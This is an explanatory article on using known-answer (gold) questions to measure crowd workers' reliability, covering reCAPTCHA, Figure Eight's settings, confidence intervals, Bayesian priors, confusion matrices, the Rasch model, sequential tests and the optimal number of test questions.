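# Known-answer questions as a measure of data quality in crowdsourcing and machine-learning data collection

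## What known-answer questions are and how they are used

Crowdsourcing means collecting information or small pieces of work from many people, usually over the internet. For example, a company that wants a million photographs labelled can post the job on a platform, where anyone willing can do a share of it, typically for a few cents a question. Much of the data used to train and test machine-learning systems is collected this way. The requester is the person or organisation that commissions and pays for the answers. A contributor is any source of answers, whether a crowd worker, a paid expert or a language model.

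Requesters usually know little about contributors' backgrounds or credentials (Hettiachchi, Kostakos and Goncalves, 2021, *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing*). Contributors in an online crowd also vary widely in expertise and motivation (Jin, Carman and colleagues, 2018, *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing Quality Control*). Some try hard but cannot tell a golden retriever from a Labrador, some can but click at random because the pay is the same, and a few enter wrong answers on purpose. All these answers look alike when they arrive, and the requester cannot simply mark them because the correct answers are what it is paying contributors to provide.

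A known-answer question is one whose correct answer the requester already has and uses to test a contributor. Platforms and papers also call it a gold question, a test question, a control question or a honeypot. The requester gets the correct answers to a small number of questions, for instance by having an expert answer them, and asks contributors these questions along with the target questions, whose answers the requester wants to learn. All the known-answer questions for a job make up the gold set. The requester counts a contributor's correct answers on the gold set to judge reliability, which means how often, and in what way, the contributor's answers to target questions are correct.

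Known-answer questions are easy to confuse with attention checks, which state or make obvious which answer to give, such as a survey line that reads "choose 'strongly disagree' here". An attention check tests whether a contributor is reading at that moment, not whether they can do the job. Someone who cannot tell a harmless mole from a melanoma can still easily follow the survey instruction.

In a spot check, a contributor answers an ordinary target question, and a trusted person later answers the same question so that the requester can grade the contributor's answer. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) used spot checks in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, an audit in which five people coded 284 research papers against a list of 37 questions. One of the lead authors reviewed a random sample of 105 papers that other people had coded.

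### Before, during and after the work

An entry quiz consists entirely of known-answer questions, and a contributor has to reach a set score on it before starting. Everyone who takes it knows it is a test, so a person can concentrate during the quiz and then stop trying. Requesters therefore also hide known-answer questions among the target questions. Jin and colleagues describe the quiz as a way to remove unqualified people and the hidden questions as a way to remove people who perform badly after they are admitted.

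Experts do spot checks after contributors have submitted their answers, and each grade takes more expert effort. When an expert answers one known-answer question, it can be used to grade every contributor who later sees it, whereas a spot check grades only the few people who happened to answer that target question. The advantage of a spot check is that the question was an ordinary one when the contributor answered it, so nothing about it could prompt special care. A target question with a trusted answer can also be added to the gold set for later contributors.

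### reCAPTCHA: one known word and one unknown

The simplest working case paired one known-answer question with one target question. It was a version of the CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to tell people from automated programs, classically by asking them to type out distorted characters shown in a picture. *reCAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues, 2008) described this version, which used the typing to help digitise old books and newspapers.

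Two optical character recognition programs, which turn scanned print into text, read each page. If they read a word differently, or if it was not in an English dictionary, the system marked the word as suspicious. It then showed website visitors a picture of that word and a picture of a control word, whose correct spelling was already on record, in random order. Visitors had to type both. If a visitor typed the control word correctly, the system let them through and recorded their other answer as a plausible reading of the unknown word.

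A correct answer to one control word is only weak evidence that the visitor's other answer is right, so the system never accepted a spelling from one visitor alone. Each human answer counted as one vote and each program's reading as half a vote, and a spelling needed 2.5 votes to win. A spelling could therefore win with two visitors and one program, or with three visitors and neither program. In the second case, the word also became a control word for other visitors. The gold set grew in this way to more than 100,000 entries. About 68 percent of words needed only two human answers. If six visitors rejected a word before any spelling had won, the system discarded it as unreadable.

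To measure reCAPTCHA's accuracy, von Ahn and colleagues had two professionals transcribe 50 *New York Times* articles, 24,080 words in all. reCAPTCHA got 99.1 percent of the words right, compared with 83.5 percent for a standard recognition program. That accuracy reflects the whole procedure, including the votes and a final correction step, so the experiment does not isolate the control word's contribution. The experiment also showed that known answers can be wrong. The professional transcripts used as the answer key originally contained 189 errors, almost as many as reCAPTCHA's 216, and the researchers had to correct them before scoring.

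It was fairly safe here to assume that someone who typed the control word correctly had also typed the unknown word correctly. Both recognition programs had failed on every control word, so the control words were hard in the same way as the unknown ones, and users could not tell them apart by position. Google, which later bought the service, shut down the two-word version in 2018 and moved to analysing visitors' behaviour.

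### One job on Figure Eight

In a labelling job, the requester needs more than one known-answer question to judge a person over many answers. Figure Eight, formerly CrowdFlower, was for years one of the best-known platforms for such jobs. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020) describes the platform's default settings.

Suppose the job is to mark tweets as violent or not violent. A new contributor first takes a quiz of ten known-answer questions and must get at least 70 percent right, or seven, to enter the job. A contributor who gets only six right is not paid and can never enter that job again, according to Appen's *Test Question Enabling and Quiz Mode* (Appen bought Figure Eight in 2019). Contributors who pass then see pages of ten tweets, nine of them target questions and one a known-answer question. The platform counts contributors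 as trusted only after they have answered at least four known-answer questions, with at least 70 percent right. A ten-question quiz already meets the minimum of four, so the minimum matters only if the requester makes the quiz shorter.

The 70 percent pass mark applies throughout the job. If the quiz answers count towards the running score, a contributor who passed with seven out of ten is removed after missing the next known-answer question, because the score falls to 7 out of 11, or 64 percent. A contributor with a perfect quiz can miss four in a row and still have 71 percent. A fifth miss in a row leads to removal, by which time the contributor has answered 45 target questions. According to Appen's *Guide To: Test Question Settings*, the platform then disregards all of the contributor's answers, including any good ones. Other people have to answer those questions again, and Jin and colleagues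 count the extra money and time as the main cost of the method. A pass mark based on so few questions will also turn away some good contributors and admit some bad ones.

*Guidelines to Figure-Eight (CrowdFlower) Platform* (2021), a user's guide, explains how the platform also uses contributors' trust scores, meaning their accuracy on known-answer questions, to combine their answers. By default, three contributors judge each tweet. For each answer, the platform adds up the trust scores of the contributors who gave it and divides by the total for everyone who judged the tweet. Suppose one contributor with a trust score of 0.95 marks a tweet as violent, and two others with scores of 0.70 and 0.75 mark it as not violent. "Not violent" wins with 1.45 out of 2.40, a confidence score of 0.60.

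With these defaults, the weighting cannot overturn a majority on a yes-or-no question, because two trusted people have a combined weight of at least 1.4 and one person has at most 1. The known-answer questions affect who takes part and how much confidence a label carries, but the label itself is the majority answer. Weights can change the outcome when there are more possible answers or more contributors per question.

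The number of known-answer questions also limits how much work each contributor can do, because the platform shows a contributor each one only once. Appen's *Test Question Best Practices* recommends 50 to 100 known-answer questions per job. With 50, a ten-question quiz leaves 40, enough for 40 pages with one known-answer question and nine target questions each, or 360 target questions in total.

The current version of the system, described in Appen's *Guide to: Test Questions in Quality Flow*, leaves more to the requester. The requester sets the length of the quiz and how often known-answer questions appear afterwards, and can let contributors continue after these questions run out, though their work is then no longer checked this way. By default, contributors see the right answer and the reason for it. If the requester hides both, contributors do not learn that the question was a test. Contributors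 can contest a question they think is wrong or unfair. If the requester then corrects or disables it, the platform recalculates the scores of the people who missed it, and those who had failed out because of it can return to work.

### Recent practice

Kaskov, Petrova and colleagues (2025) used the same components with stricter settings in *Un-Doubling Diffusion*, a study of how often image generators draw two meanings of a word at once, such as a hand and a tree for "palm". They showed about 104,000 generated images to crowd workers on two platforms. New workers did five training tasks, and those who got at least three right took a 21-task exam with a pass mark of 85 percent, or 18 correct answers. Of the 5,297 people who finished the exam, 1,138 passed.

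In the main work, each assignment had a 10 percent chance of being a honeypot, drawn from a gold set of about 2,000 images. Honeypots appeared at random, so a contributor who had just seen one could not relax for the rest of the page. The team blocked annotators who answered a honeypot incorrectly, 455 in total. This rule is much harsher than a running average, which allows for occasional mistakes, and it is bound to block some careful people. The team still paid blocked annotators because the task was hard and depended on individual associations.

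Honeypots were one of several safeguards. The system suspended anyone who labelled an image in under a second, and capped each person at 200 tasks a day. At least three people labelled every image, and the system added more, up to nine, until enough of them gave exactly the same answer. About 9 percent of the images never reached that agreement. Screening on known answers removes people who get clear cases wrong, but it does not help when the image itself is ambiguous.

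This much checking seems to be unusual, at least in research on language models. Mei and colleagues drew their 284 papers from computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025, and all of the papers used people to judge long machine-written texts. Only 6 percent reported filtering their data with attention checks or similar devices. Another figure, 22 percent, covers papers that reported any procedure to secure the quality of the judgments, mostly training periods, pilot studies and rules such as keeping only the items on which all annotators agreed. The audit has no separate count for known-answer questions, but the two groups together make up at most 28 percent of the papers.

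These figures cover only what teams reported. A team may have tested its annotators and left that out of the paper, although the coders gave credit for any mention, however brief. Many of the annotators were also people the researchers knew. Among the papers that described their annotators, half had recruited domain experts and 31 percent students, and the most common number of annotators was three. A requester working with three colleagues has less need of a gold set than one who hires a thousand people through a platform. Still, experts can read the same instructions differently. When Mei and colleagues trained their own three junior coders, all experienced in reading such papers, the coders matched the lead authors' agreed answers on 81 percent of the yes-or-no questions.

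### The assumption behind every use

Requesters use a contributor's accuracy on known-answer questions to estimate their accuracy on the target questions, so the score is useful only if the contributor does about as well on both. Appen's ideal is that contributors "will behave exactly the same on test questions" as on ordinary rows of data, and it concludes that the test questions must be indistinguishable from the rest.

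The assumption can fail when the known-answer questions are easier than the rest of the task. In the image project, the exam tasks had unambiguous answers, but thousands of the target images were so unclear that nine people did not agree on them. Someone who scored 85 percent on the exam was probably right less often about the unclear images.

A contributor's score on known-answer questions can also overstate their accuracy on the target questions if they try harder when they know that an answer counts. A quiz score shows what someone can do with full attention, but it is a poor guide to how well they will work many pages later. Hidden questions measure effort as well as skill, but only as long as contributors do not recognise them. A requester can check for a gap by reviewing a random sample of a contributor's target answers and comparing their accuracy with the contributor's score on the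 gold set.

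## From test answers to an estimate of reliability

Even if a contributor is equally accurate on known-answer and target questions, a score from ten questions is only a rough guide to that accuracy, because scores vary by chance. Someone who is right 80 percent of the time over the whole job can easily get six out of ten on one quiz and ten out of ten on another. A requester can calculate how much scores are likely to vary, and so how often a pass mark will admit or reject the wrong person.

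### The proportion correct

The simplest estimate of a contributor's accuracy is k/n, the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions asked. It assumes that each answer has the same probability p of being right and that one answer has no effect on the next. The number correct then follows a binomial distribution, and the standard error of the estimate, which is its typical distance from p, is √(p(1 − p)/n). Since p is unknown, the requester uses k/n in its place in this formula.

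For eight right out of ten, the estimate is 80 percent and the standard error is about 13 percentage points. The textbook 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 55 percent to an impossible 105 percent. The formula does even worse with a perfect score, where the standard error is zero, which wrongly implies that ten correct answers prove the contributor never makes mistakes. The Wilson interval avoids both faults. It contains every value of p that would make the observed score unsurprising, and it runs from 49 to 94 percent for eight out of ten and from 72 to 100 percent for ten out of ten.

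A score of eight out of ten on yes-or-no questions does not quite rule out random guessing. With 40 right out of 50, the interval narrows to between 67 and 89 percent. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. The best number for a fixed budget depends on what else the money could buy.

### Starting from a prior

A requester usually has some idea of how accurate contributors are before testing anyone. Bayesian estimation expresses that idea as a prior, a probability distribution over p, and updates it with the test answers. The Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), is a convenient prior because updating it takes only addition. After k right answers and n − k wrong ones, Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + k, b + n − k), with a mean of (a + k)/(a + b + n). The prior has the same effect as adding a + b imaginary answers, a of them right, to the real ones.

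Beta(1, 1) treats every accuracy from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. With this prior, eight correct answers out of ten give an estimate of 9/12, or 75 percent. In *Optimal Testing for Crowd Workers*, Bragg, Mausam and Weld (2016) used Beta(5, 2) for the average accuracy of a group of workers on yes-or-no questions, reasoning that people should do at least as well as chance. This prior has a mean of 71 percent and puts about 11 percent of the probability below one half. For a single contributor with eight out of ten, it gives 13/17, or 76 percent.

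The priors matter most when there are few answers. Someone who has answered two questions, both correctly, has a raw score of 100 percent but an estimate of 75 percent under Beta(1, 1) and 78 percent under Beta(5, 2). After 50 questions, the choice between these two priors hardly matters.

The updated distribution also gives the probability that a contributor's accuracy is above some level, which is usually what a requester wants to know. If a contributor gets seven out of ten on a quiz with a 70 percent pass mark, the flat prior gives a 43 percent chance that their true accuracy is above 70 percent, so it is more likely than not to be below the pass mark even though they passed.

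### What a pass mark lets through

The binomial distribution gives the chance that a good contributor fails the quiz or a guesser passes it. With Figure Eight's pass mark of seven out of ten, a contributor who is right 80 percent of the time has about a 12 percent chance of failing, and someone guessing at random on yes-or-no questions has about a 17 percent chance of passing. If the quiz has only four questions and requires three right answers, those chances rise to 18 percent and 31 percent.

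| Right answers required | Coin-flipper passes | 70% accurate passes | 80% accurate passes | 90% accurate passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 | 31% | 65% | 82% | 95% |
| 6 of 7 | 6% | 33% | 58% | 85% |
| 7 of 10 | 17% | 65% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 of 10 | 5% | 38% | 68% | 93% |
| 16 of 20 | 1% | 24% | 63% | 96% |

Raising the pass mark from seven to eight out of ten keeps out most of the coin-flippers who would have passed, but it also turns away almost a third of the contributors who are right 80 percent of the time. Asking more questions reduces both errors only if the pass mark lies between the accuracy of the contributors the requester wants to accept and the accuracy of those it wants to reject. A pass mark of 16 out of 20 is 80 percent, so a contributor who is right 80 percent of the time stays on the borderline however long the quiz is.

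Requesters have rarely calculated these figures. Bragg and colleagues looked at three projects that paid crowds to label relations between people and things named in a sentence, and found pass marks of 67, 80 and 85 percent. None of the papers described a way of calculating the mark. *SessionIntentBench* (2025), a dataset about what online shoppers are trying to buy, required candidates to score above 75 percent on at least 20 questions. Of 300 candidates, 11 passed that test and the project's other checks.

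A low pass rate does not show how many of the rejected people were careless. Yelp's *Towards Building a High-Quality Workforce with Mechanical Turk* (2011) reported that 35.6 percent of workers passed a basic multiple-choice test. The other 64.4 percent could have been spammers, or honest people who found the test hard or were unlucky.

The mix of applicants also affects the makeup of the group that passes. If half the applicants flip coins and half are right 80 percent of the time, coin-flippers make up 16 percent of those who score at least seven out of ten. If four in five applicants flip coins, that share rises to 44 percent. Coin-flippers who pass have an average quiz score of 74 percent, so a platform that weights answers by quiz score will at first give theirs almost as much weight as a good contributor's.

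### When one accuracy figure misleads

So far each contributor has had a single accuracy score, which is fine if all mistakes are alike. Ipeirotis (2011), in *Crowdsourcing using Mechanical Turk*, gave an example where they differ. Workers label websites as suitable for a general audience (G) or pornographic (X), and 85 percent of the sites are G. A worker who marks everything G without looking is wrong on 15 percent of the sites, while an honest worker who is right 80 percent of the time on both kinds is wrong on 20 percent. If workers had to get at least seven out of ten randomly chosen sites right to pass a quiz, the first worker would pass 95 percent of the time and the second only 88 percent.

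A confusion matrix distinguishes the two. It has a row for each true class and a column for each label, and each cell shows the share of items in that class that the contributor gives that label. The requester fills in the X row by counting how often the contributor chose each label on known-answer questions whose correct answer is X. The lazy worker's matrix has 100 percent in the G column of both rows because that worker labels every site G.

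Each row is estimated only from the known-answer questions in its class. In a gold set of 50 sites in natural proportions, only seven or eight would be X, and an 80 percent success rate on eight questions has a standard error of 14 percentage points. A requester who cares about the rare class therefore needs more known-answer questions from it than random sampling provides. Adding an imaginary answer or two to each cell, as a Beta prior does for a single accuracy, prevents implausible estimates of 0 or 100 percent in rows with few answers.

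With two classes, the matrix reduces to two numbers. Sensitivity, a, is the share of true X sites that the worker labels X, and specificity, b, is the share of true G sites that the worker labels G. Overall accuracy is the average of the two, weighted by how common each class is, so the same worker's accuracy can vary between batches. Raykar and Yu, in *Ranking annotators for crowdsourced labeling tasks*, proposed the score (a + b − 1)², which does not depend on how common the classes are. The score is 0 for the worker who always answers G and for one who flips a coin, 0.36 for the honest worker, and 1 for a perfect worker.

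The score is also 1 for a worker who always swaps the two labels. This worker would get every test question wrong, but a requester who knows about the swap can reverse the labels and get perfect data. Ipeirotis, Provost and Wang (2010), in *Quality Management on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, built their method on this distinction between bias, which a requester can reverse, and irreversible error.

Ipeirotis's slides apply it to a real person, the chief executive of the company that needed the websites classified. This time there were four ratings, with PG (parental guidance) and R (restricted) between G and X, and the executive was stricter than the official standard:

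| True rating | Labelled G | Labelled PG | Labelled R | Labelled X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 20% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| PG | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| R | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| X | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

If 85 percent of the sites are G and each other rating has 5 percent, these labels are wrong 73 percent of the time, but nearly all of them can be translated back. This worker gives the label PG only to G sites, so the requester can read PG as G. The labels G and X can be taken as they are. Only R is ambiguous, because it covers equal numbers of PG and R sites. If the requester guesses between those two, half of the 10 percent of sites labeled R will be wrong, and the overall error rate falls from 73 to 5 percent. Translation doesn't help with the worker who marks everything G, whose error rate remains 15 percent.

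To turn a matrix into a single score, Ipeirotis first uses the matrix to convert each label into a probability for each possible true class. A label is most useful when nearly all the probability falls on one class. Ipeirotis then calculates how often a guess based on those probabilities would be wrong, averages this over the contributor's labels, and compares the result with the average for someone who provides no information. The calculation can give more weight to some mistakes, such as labelling a pornographic site as fit for children. Raykar and Yu's score can't directly include such weights, but calculating it doesn't require knowing how common each class is.

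By the same conversion, a single label can be weak evidence when one class is rare. If the honest worker from the first example marks a site X, the chance that it is X rises from 15 to 41 percent, and G is still the better guess. If a second such worker independently marks it X, the chance rises to 74 percent. The honest worker's labels are therefore useful in combination with other people's, but labels from people who always answer G would leave the chance at 15 percent, however many there were. In a two-stage estimate, requesters measure reliability on known-answer questions alone and then use it to interpret the answers to target questions. They can also estimate the matrices without any known answers, from how much contributors agree with one another.

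Small samples are a particular problem for scores that give credit for reversed labels. Because Raykar and Yu's score is a square, luck in either direction raises it. Someone who answers five questions of each kind by coin flip scores 0.10 on average, instead of the true value of 0. Raykar and Yu therefore recalculated each score on 100 random resamples of the data and ranked people by the lower end of the resulting 95 percent interval. Reversing someone's labels also needs more evidence than ignoring them, because a requester who reverses them after one bad quiz may turn good answers into wrong ones.

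### Hard questions and easy ones

A confusion matrix still treats all items in a class as equally hard. If they are not, a contributor's score depends on which questions they happened to get. This matters on platforms that give each person a different quiz drawn from the gold set.

Requesters also learn less about effort from very hard questions. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models this for annotators who choose the better of two answers from a language model. In the model, an annotator agrees with an expert with probability (1 + cq)/2, where q is the annotator's quality and c is high when the choices are clear and near zero when they are close calls. When c is 0.8, an annotator of quality 1 agrees with the expert 90 percent of the time and one of quality 0.5 agrees 70 percent of the time. When c is 0.2, they agree 60 and 55 percent of the time. To tell these two annotators apart with a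 5 percent risk of mistaking either one for the other, the requester needs about 40 questions when c is 0.8 and more than 1,000 when c is 0.2.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) advises using known-answer questions whose answers are certain. It also recommends that these questions follow the same distribution as the rest, so that people behave consistently on both. A requester cannot fully satisfy both conditions when many of the target questions are close calls.

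The Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960 for educational and psychological tests, adjusts scores for question difficulty. It assigns each contributor an ability θ and each question a difficulty d on the same scale. The probability of a right answer is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − d)). This is 50 percent when ability equals difficulty, 73 percent when ability is one point higher, 88 percent when it is two points higher, and 27 percent when it is one point lower.

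Suppose a gold set contains easy questions with a difficulty of −1 and hard ones with a difficulty of 1. Anna's quiz has eight hard questions and two easy ones, Ben's has eight easy and two hard, and both get six out of ten. With a pass mark of seven, both fail. To estimate each person's ability, the requester finds the value of θ at which the expected number of right answers on that person's quiz equals the number observed. This gives about 1.1 for Anna and −0.2 for Ben. The model then predicts that on a question with a difficulty of 0, Anna will be right 75 percent of the time and Ben 45 percent.

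The correction removes an unfairness, but the estimate is still imprecise because the quiz is short. The standard error of Anna's ability is about 0.7, so the predicted 75 percent could be anywhere from roughly 45 to 92 percent. The requester also has to know how hard each question is, and can estimate that only after many people have answered the question. Someone who gets everything right has no finite ability estimate, so here too the requester needs a prior.

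The basic model also leaves out guessing. It predicts that a weak contributor will get almost every hard question wrong, but on a yes-or-no question anyone can be right half the time by chance. A common extension adds a floor of one half to the probability of a right answer. This helps distinguish honest people with modest skills, who do well on easy questions and drop towards 50 percent on hard ones, from people who are not trying and get about half right at every level. On a quiz of only hard questions, both get similar scores and fail, although the requester could have used the honest contributor for the easier work.

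### When to stop testing

A test of fixed length wastes questions on people whose quality is clear early. Someone who gets the first seven right probably does not need another 13. But a requester cannot apply an ordinary pass mark after every answer and expect the error rates in the table above, because each additional check is another chance to reject someone for an unlucky run. Under the one-mistake rule in the image study by Kaskov and colleagues, someone who gets 95 percent of the hidden test questions right has only a 36 percent chance of getting through 20 of them without being rejected, which takes about 200 tasks at the study's rate of testing.

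*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) describes the sequential probability ratio test, which is designed for checking after every observation. The requester picks an unacceptable accuracy and a good one, say 50 and 80 percent. After each answer, the requester calculates the ratio of how probable the answers so far would be at 80 percent accuracy to how probable they would be at 50 percent. A right answer multiplies this ratio by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and a wrong answer multiplies it by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, so one mistake cancels out about two right answers.

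To hold the rates of wrong admission and wrong rejection to about 5 percent each, the requester admits the contributor when the ratio reaches 19, rejects when it falls to 1/19, and otherwise asks another question. Starting from the first question, seven right answers in a row are enough for admission and four wrong ones for rejection. By Wald's approximation, the test takes an average of 14 questions for a contributor who is right 80 percent of the time and 12 for one who guesses at random and is right half the time. A quiz of fixed length needs 28 questions and a pass mark of 19 to keep both error rates below 5 percent.

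Wald and Wolfowitz proved that any test with error rates no higher than this one's needs, on average, at least as many questions for each of these two contributors. The theorem covers only those two accuracies. Someone who is right 66 percent of the time falls between them, so the ratio drifts in neither direction and the test takes about 20 questions on average, sometimes many more. Requesters usually need to set a maximum number of questions.

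The requester also has to choose the two accuracies before seeing the answers. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses Wald's test to decide when a language model has produced enough answers to a prompt. It notes that the classical guarantee covers two known hypotheses, fixed in advance, and a single final decision. The guarantee does not cover a requester who adjusts the standard as results come in or keeps retesting people after admitting them.

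A Bayesian requester can instead stop testing when the updated distribution is clear enough, for example when there is a 95 percent chance that the contributor's accuracy is above 70 percent, or a 95 percent chance that it is below. Under either Beta(1, 1) or Beta(5, 2), a new contributor needs eight right answers in a row to be admitted. Rejection takes four wrong answers at the start under Beta(5, 2) but only two under Beta(1, 1), so this rule rejects people very quickly with a flat prior, even though such a prior may look neutral.

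All these rules produce a single decision about whether to admit someone, but a contributor who passes may later get tired or stop trying. Bragg and colleagues designed a controller that chooses, before every question, whether to give the worker a known-answer question, give a target question or dismiss the worker. It keeps updating the probability that the worker belongs to a skilled group and is still working carefully. Each correct answer to a target question adds one point, and each wrong answer subtracts enough that a worker exactly at the requester's target accuracy would average zero points. If the target accuracy is 75 percent, a wrong answer subtracts three points.

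In simulations, the controller tested new workers several times and then gave them about one known-answer question for every six questions. A wrong answer led to more tests. When the simulated workers never became careless, the best policy was to do all the testing at the start.

The researchers also replayed answers that Mechanical Turk workers had given when matching names in sentences to Wikipedia entries. They compared the controller with a seven-question entry test that allowed one mistake, using a target accuracy of 85 percent. On one dataset, the controller collected 2,656 labels that were 90.8 percent correct, while the entry test collected 2,895 that were 87.5 percent correct. Without testing, 79.8 percent of labels were correct. On a second dataset, the controller's gain over the entry test was only 0.9 percentage points, largely because the weaker workers tended to leave early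 on their own. On the third, few workers were good enough, and neither method reached 80 percent accuracy.

The experiment used recorded answers shuffled into random order, so it could not show whether the controller catches real people who become careless. The workers also could not react to being tested, because they had given all their answers before the controller existed.

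## How many known-answer questions to ask

A requester who tests people only to decide whether to admit them can stop testing once the result is clear. But many requesters keep all their contributors and use the known answers to correct or weight each person's other answers. Each known-answer question then replaces a target question that the contributor could have answered for the same pay. Too few known-answer questions make the corrections poor, and too many leave few answers to correct.

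Liu, Steyvers and Ihler (2013), in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, calculated the best balance between known-answer questions and other questions when workers estimate numbers, such as prices, probabilities and winning margins in sport.

### The square-root rule

Suppose contributors guess the prices of household goods. In the simplest model, an answer x is the true price μ plus the contributor's personal bias b plus random noise e:

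x = μ + b + e

Someone who tends to guess $5 too low has a bias of −$5. The noise averages zero. The model assumes that a contributor's bias is the same on every question and that the noise has the same variance, σ², for everyone.

Each contributor answers l questions, of which k are known-answer questions. On each of these k questions, the requester subtracts the true price from the answer, which leaves b + e. The average of the k differences is an estimate of the contributor's bias, with variance σ²/k. The requester then subtracts this estimate from the contributor's answers to the target questions. A corrected answer still contains its own noise, with variance σ², and the mistake in the estimated bias, with variance σ²/k. If r contributors answer each target question and the requester averages their corrected answers, the expected squared error is

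(σ²/r)(1 + 1/k)

More known-answer questions reduce only the factor in brackets, which never falls below 1, whereas more answers per target question reduce the whole error. With m contributors and n target questions, r is m(l − k)/n, so r falls as k rises. Substituting this into the formula and setting the derivative to zero gives k² + 2k = l, so the best k is √(l + 1) − 1, or roughly the square root of l. The best whole number is √(l + 5/4) − 3/2, rounded up.

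The table shows the result when 100 contributors answer 100 questions each, there are 100 target questions, and the noise has a standard deviation (σ) of $10.

| Known-answer questions per contributor | Answers per target question | Expected squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 2.02 | $1.42 |
| 4 | 96 | 1.30 | $1.14 |
| 9 | 91 | 1.22 | $1.10 |
| 20 | 80 | 1.31 | $1.15 |
| 30 | 70 | 1.48 | $1.21 |
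| 50 | 50 | 2.04 | $1.43 |

The exact optimum is 9 known-answer questions. A requester who asks 1 or 50 would need about two-thirds more contributors to get the same accuracy as with 9. But any number from 4 to 22 keeps the squared error within 10 percent of the minimum, so the requester does not need to follow the rule closely.

If the requester knew everyone's bias without testing, all 100 answers could go to target questions, and the squared error would be σ²/100. At the optimum it is about σ²/82, so not knowing the biases is equivalent to losing 18 answers per target question. The tests use nine of those answers, and the errors that remain in the bias corrections have the same effect as losing the other nine.

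Under this rule, the share of known-answer questions falls as the job gets longer, from 2 in 10 to 9 in 100 and 31 in 1,000. Requesters usually keep the share fixed. Bragg and colleagues describe 10 to 30 percent as typical, and the three projects they looked at used 13, 20 and 30 percent. In the price example, a fixed 20 percent would be right for someone who answers ten questions, but someone who answers 1,000 would get 200 known-answer questions, and the squared error would be 18 percent above the minimum. The comparison is rough because the three projects collected labels, not numbers, and used known-answer questions to dismiss people.

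The best number is higher if some contributors are noisier than others. It is near √(2l) if they have no bias, and near √(3l) if they also differ in bias. For 100 questions, that means 12 and 15. These results are approximations for large numbers of known-answer questions and contributors.

All these formulas are for numerical answers. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021) repeats the square root as a rule of thumb for estimation tasks. The rule has not been proved for yes-or-no labels or confusion matrices.

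### Learning from the target answers too

Contributors' answers to target questions also contain information about their biases. If two people price the same 50 items and one person's guesses are $8 higher on average, that person's bias is probably about $8 higher, whatever the true prices are. Joint estimation uses such comparisons by inferring the biases and the unknown prices together from all the responses.

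Comparing contributors with each other cannot reveal a bias that they all share. If they all guess $5 too low, their answers look the same as if every item cost $5 less. The requester needs known answers to find this shared error, but a joint estimate can pool all the contributors' test answers to find it. A two-stage estimate has to estimate each person's bias separately from that person's own k test answers, so it needs more known-answer questions.

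Liu and colleagues analysed the case of equal numbers of contributors and target questions, with questions assigned at random. The best number of known-answer questions per contributor is then approximately the total number of questions each contributor answers divided by the square root of the number of target questions. If each contributor answers 100 questions, the exact optimum is 5 for 400 target questions and 1 for 10,000. For a two-stage estimate, the optimum is 9 in both cases.

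The joint estimate works well only if the contributors' target questions overlap enough. If half the contributors price only kitchen goods and the other half only garden tools, the requester can't compare the two groups and has to find each group's common error separately. Assigning questions at random makes such a split unlikely.

### Tests on prices and football games

Liu and colleagues tested the rules on two existing datasets. In one, 155 undergraduates had estimated the prices of 80 household items. In the other, 386 people had predicted the point difference in 245 American football games, and the researchers used bookmakers' point spreads as the correct answers. They treated some items as known and the rest as targets, assigned each person a random selection of both, and averaged the error over 500 repetitions.

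For the football forecasts, the best number of known-answer questions was close to the predicted number for both methods. For the prices, it was somewhat higher than predicted, perhaps because the model left out something about how people guess prices. But using the predicted number raised the error only slightly, as expected, since the error changes little near the optimum.

The two groups also made different kinds of mistakes. The students all tended to guess too low, so correcting for bias helped much more than giving less weight to noisy contributors. The football forecasters had no common bias, but some were noisier than others, so weighting worked better for them. A method that did both was best when each person answered many questions. With few questions, it was sometimes worse than a simpler method because it had too little data to estimate both bias and noise well.

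The researchers also simulated a requester using the wrong model, by giving the simulated contributors biases and then applying a method that assumed they had none. For the two-stage estimate, the best number of known-answer questions was still close to the predicted √(2l). The joint estimate needed almost half of the questions to have known answers, and its error was still much larger than the two-stage estimate's.

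This probably happened because most of the simulated contributors erred in the same direction, which made the consensus wrong too. The joint estimate then gave the most weight to the people who agreed with that consensus. The two-stage estimate compares people only with the known answers, so a shared error cannot make them look reliable. The students who all guessed too low show that real contributors can share an error.

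When the model is right, a joint estimate needs fewer known-answer questions and, in the example with 400 target questions, lowers the squared error by roughly a tenth. But it can raise the error by much more than that if the model is wrong. Liu and colleagues recommend using the minimum number of known-answer questions only when the model fits well. Otherwise, they recommend a two-stage estimate or a better model. The requester needs more known-answer questions than that minimum to find out how well the model fits.

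### Choosing whom to hire

A requester can also test a pool of people and give the remaining work only to the best of them. Li and Liu (2015), in *Cheaper and Better*, studied how many to hire after everyone has answered ten known-answer questions. Hiring fewer people than the budget allows can be better, because the requester knows only roughly how much to trust each person, and weaker contributors can outvote the good ones.

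For yes-or-no questions, their method gives each person the value (2w − 1)² − 4v, where w is the share of test questions answered correctly and v is the estimated variance of that share. The first part is larger the further someone is from random guessing, and the second part is a penalty for uncertainty. On a ten-question test, ten right answers give a value of 1.00, nine give 0.60, eight give 0.29 and seven give 0.07. The requester ranks people by value and adds them to the panel one at a time, starting with the highest. At each step, the requester divides the sum of the panel's values by the square root of its size. The best panel is the one with the highest result.

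Suppose the five best candidates have ten, nine, nine, eight and eight right answers. The results for panels of one to five people are 1.00, 1.13, 1.27, 1.24 and 1.24, so the requester should hire three.

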